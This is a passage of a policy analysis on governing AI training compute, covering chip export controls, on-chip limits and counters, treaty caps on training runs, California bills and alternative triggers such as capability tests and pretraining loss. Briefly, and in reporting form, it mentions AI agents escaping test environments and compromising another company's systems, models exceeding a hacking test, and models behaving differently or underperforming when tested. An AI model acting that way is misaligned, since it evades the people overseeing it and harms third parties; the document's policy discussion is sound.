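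The second condition reflected the physics of large clusters, but Nvidia easily designed around it. It soon sold a version of the A100 in China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but connections of only 400 GB/s. It also sold a similar version of the H100, the H800. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thousands of times less than the 2 × 10^28 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected data movement to reduce utilisation on H100s. Slower connections could make a run of this size less convenient, but did not prevent it.

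In October 2023 the bureau dropped the bandwidth condition. The new rule restricted chips based on their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area, and it covered the A800 and H800. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

Memory controls affect the use of models more than the size of pretraining runs. When a model generates text, the chip has to read parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Reinforcement learning also depends on fast memory, because the model generates its own attempts during training. Memory controls therefore restrict two ways of improving performance, inference and reinforcement learning, that a limit on pretraining would leave open.

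Policy has since loosened for some chips. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing licence applications for sales to China case by case for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, qualified. In April 2026 Ansari still described performance thresholds as the test for whether a chip was restricted.

Export controls also depend on knowing where chips end up after a sale. Ansari describes a check in which trusted servers send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check would help regulators find chips that had left an approved country, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

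### RAND's "fixed set"

Researchers at the RAND Corporation have proposed building a communication limit into chips so that some could be exempted from export controls. In their "fixed set" design, a chip can communicate at high speed only with an authorised group of other chips, called a pod, and its links to anything outside the pod are slow. An export regulator could then let a buyer have powerful chips with less risk that the buyer would combine them into a huge cluster. Ansari also mentions the idea, from a US government request for comments, of limiting traffic outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s, about a fiftieth of what InfiniBand provides for each H100.

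The effect on training depends mainly on the size of the pod. A run that fits into one pod isn't affected at all. For a larger run, suppose that every pod holds a copy of the model and the pods exchange gradients after each step. Each pod has to receive about two numbers per parameter, or 4 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format, and its chips can share the traffic equally. The exchange begins to delay training when it takes as long as the arithmetic for one step:

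4 × parameters ÷ (chips per pod × bandwidth per chip) = run length × batch size ÷ training tokens

With 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes:

largest run without delay ≈ 1.5 × chips per pod × bandwidth per chip × run length × batch size

The bandwidth here is in bytes per second and the run length is in seconds. The table shows results for H100s with 1 GB/s of bandwidth outside the pod and a 100-day run.

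| Chips per pod | Largest run inside one pod (FLOP) | Largest run without delay, batches of 4 million tokens (FLOP) | Largest run without delay, batches of 60 million tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |

With pods of 10,000 chips, the limit would seriously slow a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP but have little effect on one of 10^26. With pods of 1,000, the effect on a run of 10^26 would depend on the batch size. These figures are rough and probably too low, because the calculation leaves out other ways of dividing the work and assumes an exchange after every step. Ansari quotes a warning that progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of such restrictions increasingly questionable.

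Smaller runs would remain possible under almost any version of the design. A pod of 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months. To stop a single pod from reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a regulator would have to keep pods below about 2,900 H100s. The cap would have to be lower for newer chips, so it would make more sense to define a pod by its total speed than by its number of chips. Because algorithms keep improving, a pod of any given speed could train more capable models each year.

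#### Who would pay for the restriction?

Most people who use AI models would probably notice little if chips were limited to pods of a few hundred, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it.

Scientific users would lose more, because climate models and molecular simulations can also need thousands of chips that communicate quickly. According to Ansari, nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training but still permit this kind of work. Cloud companies would also lose flexibility. They move chips between customers and replace broken ones, and with a fixed pod some of those changes would need new authorisation.

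The design is also a long way from use. Chips linked by NVLink already communicate faster within their group than outside it, but no existing chip enforces the restriction against its owner's wishes. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative and considers it more realistic in the near term to limit cluster size through equipment outside the chips, such as the network.

### Counting operations on the chip

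Chips could instead count their own operations and stop when they reach an authorised total. This would suit a law about training compute better than a bandwidth limit would, because it measures operations directly and doesn't depend on where the chips are. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security circuits would be spread over a chip, and each would disable part of it unless the owner renewed a digital licence. On a chip like the H100, the circuits would use less than 1% of the transistors.

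The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, which regulators could use when companies cooperate. But the manufacturer intended them for finding faults, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to report a false number. To measure a training run, a regulator would also need to add up the counts from thousands of chips and separate the run's operations from the chips' other work.

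Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began in December 2026, secure versions would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 would not have this protection. They are enough for very large runs, although they will matter less as owners replace them.

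## What would a legal cap on training runs achieve?

A legal cap could stop developers from training ever larger models, but models would keep improving unless governments also restricted research into more efficient training. Physical limits would not help enforce a cap, because every proposed cap is far below them. The largest existing data centre could exceed any of these caps within three weeks, so governments would have to find and monitor nearly all the world's AI chips.

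The best-known proposals would use an international treaty to cap the size of a single training run. A California bill from December 2026 would instead limit how much of their computing power the largest developers can use for research.

### The proposed caps

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (the stages after pretraining) above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Article IV of the draft requires countries to report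 these runs in advance and hand over the training code. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, however large.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he has since revised. His count includes all the computation behind a model's output. For a distilled model, that would include the compute used to train its teacher.

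*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same cap, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It is the main policy proposal of the non-profit organisation ControlAI. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI recommended that the US government introduce licences for smaller runs and for data centres, but left out the cap. Miotti and Wasil had earlier recommended a much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), describing it as around the size of ChatGPT.

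The remaining figure, 10^25 FLOP, is less firm. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the cap in Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. But that paper gives the number as an example from other regulatory proposals, in which training runs above it receive closer scrutiny.

| Proposal | Cap on one run (FLOP) | Limit on speed or cluster size | Licensing, reporting or monitoring starts at |
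|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 (as an example) | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s for AI in use | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Aguirre's speed limit applies to a finished model while it produces output, so it would restrain inference scaling rather than training. If Miotti and colleagues' speed limit applies to training clusters, it is much stricter than their cap on training runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In nine months, about the longest run that makes commercial sense, it could perform just under 10^26 FLOP.

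### How far the caps are below the physical limits

The next table compares the caps with Grok 4's training run (5 × 10^26 FLOP), the largest publicly known, and with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the lowest estimate of the size at which moving data between chips starts to reduce utilisation. The last column shows how long Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, would take to reach each cap at 40% utilisation.

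| Cap (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with 2 × 10^28 | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500 times smaller | 20,000 times smaller | 28 minutes |
| 10^25 | 50 times smaller | 2,000 times smaller | 5 hours |
| 10^27 | 2 times larger | 20 times smaller | 20 days |

A country that left a treaty could therefore break the cap almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they decided against having the coalition dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Doing so might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, which would give other countries time to intervene, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Their treaty relies instead on inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, unspecified action to disrupt a project.

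### The case for capping compute

A compute cap, like a compute threshold, applies before training starts, so developers are unlikely to break it by accident. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a direct ban on dangerous abilities could come too late, because a dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it exists.

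Containing a dangerous model would be much harder than preventing its training. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, as Barnett points out, so a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A few chips are enough to run such a model, so inspectors would have to monitor even very small clusters.

A treaty could also free companies and countries from a race that some would prefer not to run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

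None of this determines where the cap should be. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the right decision is to brake. It chose 10^24 FLOP, which costs around a million dollars, partly because it expected algorithms to improve during the one or two years before a treaty could take effect. It calls the choice a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available by then, won't produce superintelligence. The fog analogy supports a low cap, but gives no reason to choose 10^24 FLOP over 10^23.

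Aguirre can accept a cap a thousand times higher because he wants it only to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence. He would use licensing and strict legal liability to deal with AI at roughly human level. In *Keep the Future Human*, he concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to keep AI from seriously disrupting society. No publicly known training run would have exceeded the cap he proposes.

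### Efficiency gains and a ban on research

Developers under a cap could still improve their models with better algorithms and data. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of 3, then after 5.7 years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run that uses today's methods and as much compute as Grok 4's. If it falls by a factor of 60, that would take 1.5 years.

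The permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink as well. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and don't think governments should.

Scher and colleagues' solution is to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, along with research that would help people evade the treaty. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The ban would also make the cap a more reliable limit on ability, because compute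 predicts ability better when algorithms aren't improving.

The research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty. Inspectors can count chips, but ideas leave little physical evidence, and Barnett expects some states to refuse access to classified programmes. He also warns that restricting human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. In 2025 MIRI thought AI might carry out frontier research autonomously within a couple of years, so a treaty that took several years to negotiate could come too late for such restrictions to work.

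Governments could instead lower the cap as training became more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous record. Governments would then not have to police ideas, but each time they lowered the cap, more clusters, including smaller ones, would be powerful enough to break it.

### Hidden clusters

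A low cap is harder to verify than a high one because it takes fewer chips to break it. The table shows how long hidden clusters of H100s would take to reach each cap at 40% utilisation. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | How easy the site is to find | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
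| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hotel or hospital | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A developer with a container full of chips could break Scher and colleagues' cap within a year. Breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP in that time would take a site so large that its owner would struggle to hide it. Governments therefore have to choose between a higher cap that they could probably enforce but that would permit every known model, and a lower cap that would prevent new frontier models but that a small secret project could break.

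MIRI accepts that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. It calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. At the same speed, however, it would pass 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's reporting threshold, in about a week.

Tracking new chips would help. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips escaped tracking, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the treaty began. But as long as algorithms improved, any chips that stayed hidden could train more capable models every year.

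#### What Anthropic's small runs mean for a treaty

When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, the LessWrong user backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, a proposal for a lasting slowdown that would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. This was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances. If frontier models need less compute than assumed in Plan A, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than expected and that a pause could not last as long.

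Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that training Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a covert project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

Nesov is right that the typical Claude model is the wrong benchmark, but by his numbers inspectors would still have little margin for error. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of that size. If efficiency tripled once more, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough, and even sites that nobody had tried to hide would become hard to find. A treaty would stay enforceable for much longer if the most dangerous capabilities required,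 say, 10^28 FLOP, but nobody knows whether they do.

### What a cap would cost

Scher and colleagues list the disadvantages of their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose secrets. They would reduce these losses by exempting uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They would introduce the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures, because they saw no political will for the whole treaty in 2025.

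Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that governments would not tolerate a risk close to that in nuclear power or other industries. They accept that even five years of restrictions could reduce the risk substantially, although the restrictions might last for decades. This argument depends on the size of the risk and on how much of it the treaty would remove. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or expects secret projects to defeat the treaty, has much less reason to accept the restrictions.

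Critics also worry that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development is more dangerous, because it could give one to ten people control of a superintelligence. But people could control a superintelligence only if it obeyed its owners, and the treaty's main justification is that developers are not on course to build one that would.

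### Delaying a single run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which is 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

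Such a small effect makes sense because the delay stops very little of the work that leads to more capable models. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and can use the waiting chips for experiments. The run can then include whatever the researchers learned during the delay. If efficiency triples every year, six weeks of progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 12%, which would shorten a 100-day run by 12 days. Anthropic's competitors also keep working, and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

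A cap on single training runs could have a similar weakness if it didn't also limit research, because companies could still use their spare chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and AI agents that do research. The cap would have a larger effect, though, because it would last much longer than six weeks and apply to every developer.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit research directly. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Its two main rules would apply from 1 April 2027, according to the AI Futures Project article *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

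One rule would limit what percentage of its computing power a "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other would make the developer wait after each change to a frontier model's parameters before using the model to automate frontier research. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this rule.

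The rules would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the waiting period. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum amount of compute for safety.

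A limit on the research share would not cap the size of any single run. Suppose a developer has two million H100-equivalents, uses 60% of them for research and has to reduce that to 30%. It could still put the remaining 600,000 into one run and reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twice the highest of the treaty caps. Its total research compute would halve at first, but if its capacity grew fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level after six months. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect the percentage limit to work mainly at the start. They think the waiting period would matter more later, once AI systems do most of the research, because it would keep the newest model from immediately helping to build its successor.

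#### Supporters and objections

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsoring the bill, as are the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it and lists several supporters who work at the companies it would restrict, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. He writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks that risk is worth taking. An OpenAI employee known as Roon had mixed feelings because of the percentage limit. Mowshowitz also describes a companion bill, AB 1, which would lower the threshold in California's existing law from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. He mentions another, SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

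Lifland and colleagues also support SB 27, and advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think it could gain about a year if everything went well, but they have many objections to the details. The most serious is that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies could do their research with models below that threshold, and a new one can probably already beat larger models that are several months old. The $1 billion test has the same gap, because it counts only research on models above the threshold. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below it.

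Developers could also easily manipulate the percentage, since the bill counts operations and lets each developer decide how to measure them. If a developer used half its chips for research with 16-bit numbers and the other half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, research would account for only about a third of the operations. Developers could also leave research to start-ups, which could use the newest models without a waiting period. Independent checks of the reported figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect.

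Lifland and colleagues worry most that the bill would do too little and come too late. April 2027 is very soon by legislative standards, but Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, and the others expect one later that year.

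## What could regulators measure besides the size of a training run?

Regulators could measure a developer's revenue, research spending or total computing power, or a model's test results or pretraining loss. None of these can fully replace training compute. Tests are the best guide to a model's abilities, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Financial figures are available in advance, but they describe the company rather than the model. The most practical option is probably a low compute threshold that applies only to large developers, followed by tests of their models.

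| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | Known before training? | How a developer could game it | What it misses | Useful if runs stop growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP plus a size test | Partly, from chip and cloud records | Yes | Leave out compute for synthetic data | Small developers | Yes, if the number falls over time |
| Revenue | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Delay sales | Rich companies with nothing to sell | Yes |
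| Research spending | With an audit | Yes | Outsource research | Cheap but capable models | Yes |
| Total computing power | Partly, from chip sales | Yes | Spread chips over affiliates | Small, efficient developers | Yes |
| Capability tests | With access to the model | No | Train the model to do badly | Abilities nobody tests for | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | With access and a shared text | Roughly | Worsen the score on purpose | Gains from later training | Partly |

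### A lower threshold for large developers

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers capable models that a threshold of 10^26 misses, but it gets cheaper to reach every year. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, and if chips keep improving at the recent rate, that will fall to about $3 million in three years. Training costs would then no longer keep small companies outside the rules, but regulators could exempt them with a test of company size.

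Anthropic has recommended this combination since June 2026, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill the company had written. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The law would use compute to define frontier models and expected harm to decide which of them the government could block. A company spokesperson defended the draft's contents as sensible policies for Congress to act on.

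David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, attacked the threshold on X. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes. A law meant for the most powerful models could then protect the companies that build them from cheaper competitors.

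Four days later, Sam McCandlish gave the most detailed reply, a disclosure, reported by 机器之心, about the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models. The disclosure weakens Sacks's claim that 10^25 is 100 times below the frontier, because some of the models under 10^26 had advanced the frontier.

The figures don't resolve Sacks's objection about costs, which depends on how the law defines a large developer. California's revenue test applies only to the fuller duties, so if the state lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, a startup with a $10 million training run would still have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Under Anthropic's recommendation, the startup would be exempt until it became a large developer.

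Sacks still has a point about the long term, because a size test fixed in dollars covers more companies as the industry grows. Startups that modify open-weight models could also exceed 10^25 FLOP after spending very little themselves, if the law counted the compute used for the original model.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no threshold, covers companies of every size and would work the same way if training runs stopped growing. But courts award damages only after harm has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Liability can therefore supplement rules that apply before release but is a poor replacement for them.

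### California's review and the Hugging Face incident

California is considering the same change in AB 1, a bill that would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The bill followed a review, published on 18 November 2026, that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

The recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. None of the recommendations mentions the 10^26 threshold. If the baseline standards really applied to every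 company, a compute threshold would matter less, since it would decide only who had additional duties.

The governor's office justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The Hugging Face incident fits that description. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi described hundreds of AI agents working together to get around security controls and compromise another company's systems.

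*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack by OpenAI's models. McCandlish blamed the threshold of 10^26 for the gap, but the law's definition of a reportable incident may also have contributed. Most of the incidents defined in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, and that counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody might therefore not have been reportable even with a threshold of 10^25.

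Lawmakers would probably have to broaden the definition of an incident as well as lower the threshold. The review recommends expanding incident reporting. Unlike every measure in the table, incident reports show what a model has actually done, but they can't replace a threshold because they arrive after the event.

Congress could make some of these changes irrelevant. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would instead set a federal minimum.

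### Revenue and research spending

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball (who has since joined OpenAI) and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating companies instead of models. They argued that a trigger based on individual models would become outdated as training methods changed. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves across all its work, such as how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger.

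Their argument about changing methods has become stronger since then. A company that switches from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from one large run to thousands of experiments, still spends the money. A spending threshold would therefore keep working if training runs stopped growing. It would also cover a developer's unreleased models and research, if the law's duties extended to them.

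No American state relies on company size alone. While California's SB 53 was going through the legislature, an Assembly committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million so that the law wouldn't overburden small startups. By September 2025 lawmakers had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to meet opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. These changes suggest that lawmakers chose the number more by political bargaining than by estimating risk.

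Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, and a company knows its revenue before it starts a training run. But revenue measures sales, and a laboratory with no customers could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass $500 million in January and avoid the fuller duties until the following year.

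Research spending avoids both problems, but it is harder to define. California's SB 27, for instance, counts compute and staff costs towards its $1 billion test. An engineer may work on both a product and a new training method, and the company decides how to divide that salary. A developer could also buy research from a smaller firm. Such manipulation would rarely matter if the threshold were far below the leading companies' budgets. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, so it would have to hide 98% of that to get below $1 billion.

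A proposed ballot initiative in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size side by side:

- a market value above $10 billion, if AI is a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or another figure set by a commission
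- more than 500 employees in AI research, development, safety or deployment

A laboratory with no revenue would still meet the test for capital raised. If meeting any one test is enough, a long list is harder to avoid, but it also covers more companies that pose little risk. The initiative therefore also requires that the company develop or control AI systems with frontier capabilities.

All the financial measures miss small developers. According to the findings at the beginning of SB 53, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Within a few years, a small company could afford a run that matches one of 10^26 FLOP today. A test for large companies would exempt that run, so lawmakers who adopt a size test are assuming that dangerous abilities will appear at large companies first and that they can respond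 before the abilities spread. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, notes that the choice of which companies to cover is still open in California.

### Total computing power

Regulators could also add up all the compute a developer uses for training, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could do this much work in a year:

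1.7 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP

A single training run of 10^26 FLOP is less than half a percent of that total, so a threshold for single runs leaves out nearly all the compute that a large developer uses. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP a year for the whole company would cover any developer that kept about 79,000 H100s busy all year.

A developer's total compute is harder to game than the size of one run, because moving compute between stages of training doesn't change the total. Regulators can check a developer's figures against chip sales and cloud companies' bills. But a developer could spread its chips over affiliates and partners, so the law would have to count all of those chips together. The total is also a poor guide to danger if most of the compute goes to running models for customers. A company that ran an old model for a billion people could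 exceed the threshold without doing any frontier research.

A breakdown of a developer's compute by use would be more informative than the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. The breakdown is much harder for an outsider to verify than the total, because the same chip can serve a customer one minute and run an experiment the next. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and check such figures.

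If communication delays stopped training runs from growing, a developer's total computing power would become a more useful measure, because it would include the chips used for other work instead. But in a general chip shortage, the leading developers' totals would also stop growing, while better algorithms would still let them do more with the same hardware.

### Capability tests

Capability tests measure abilities directly, so they catch a dangerous model regardless of how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices would simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in success rates would show how much the model helped. Some developers already specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards. The 2025 amendments to SB 53 asked developers to disclose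 when a model crossed capability thresholds they had set.

A legal trigger needs a scale that lasts longer than individual tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to combine tests that different models have taken. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and fits them to the scores:

score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

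S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models take several of the same tests, the method can place them all on one scale and add harder tests as models master the old ones. Regulators could set a threshold on such a scale, although an average over many skills could hide one dangerous skill in an otherwise weak model.

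Test designers have to write harder tests as models improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded on about 20% of a test of reproducing research results, and had mastered it fifteen months later. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result is only a lower bound on its ability.

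A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that oversight based on benchmarks misses the ways models "perform for the test", and recommends oversight based on inquiry instead. If high scores brought legal duties, developers would have a reason to train models to score badly. Evaluators can look for hidden abilities by training the model further, but they need access to its parameters and a lot of expertise.

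Tests can themselves be dangerous. In late July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models went beyond the vulnerabilities the test covered, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

The main weakness of capability tests as a legal trigger is that a developer can't run them until at least part of the training is complete, although it can forecast a score earlier. Regulators therefore still need to use compute or company size to decide who has to run the tests and secure the model in the meantime.

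### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a series of common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to exceed each limit until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone he suggested was a replacement for the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He proposed the limits as an industry standard, but regulators could use the same measurements to set a legal threshold or cap.

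Pachocki expresses the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is usually defined as *e* raised to the power of the loss per token, so GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expected new and possibly unforeseen abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about two. He also expected models in that range to get better at recognising tests, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

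Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold based on loss would account for efficiency gains in pretraining, even if training runs stopped growing, because a better algorithm or data set lowers the loss without using more FLOP. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also predict a run's final loss fairly well from smaller runs and watch it fall during training, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

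Regulators might have to act quickly. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, and at that rate it would cross Pachocki's range in about seven weeks.

#### Comparing developers

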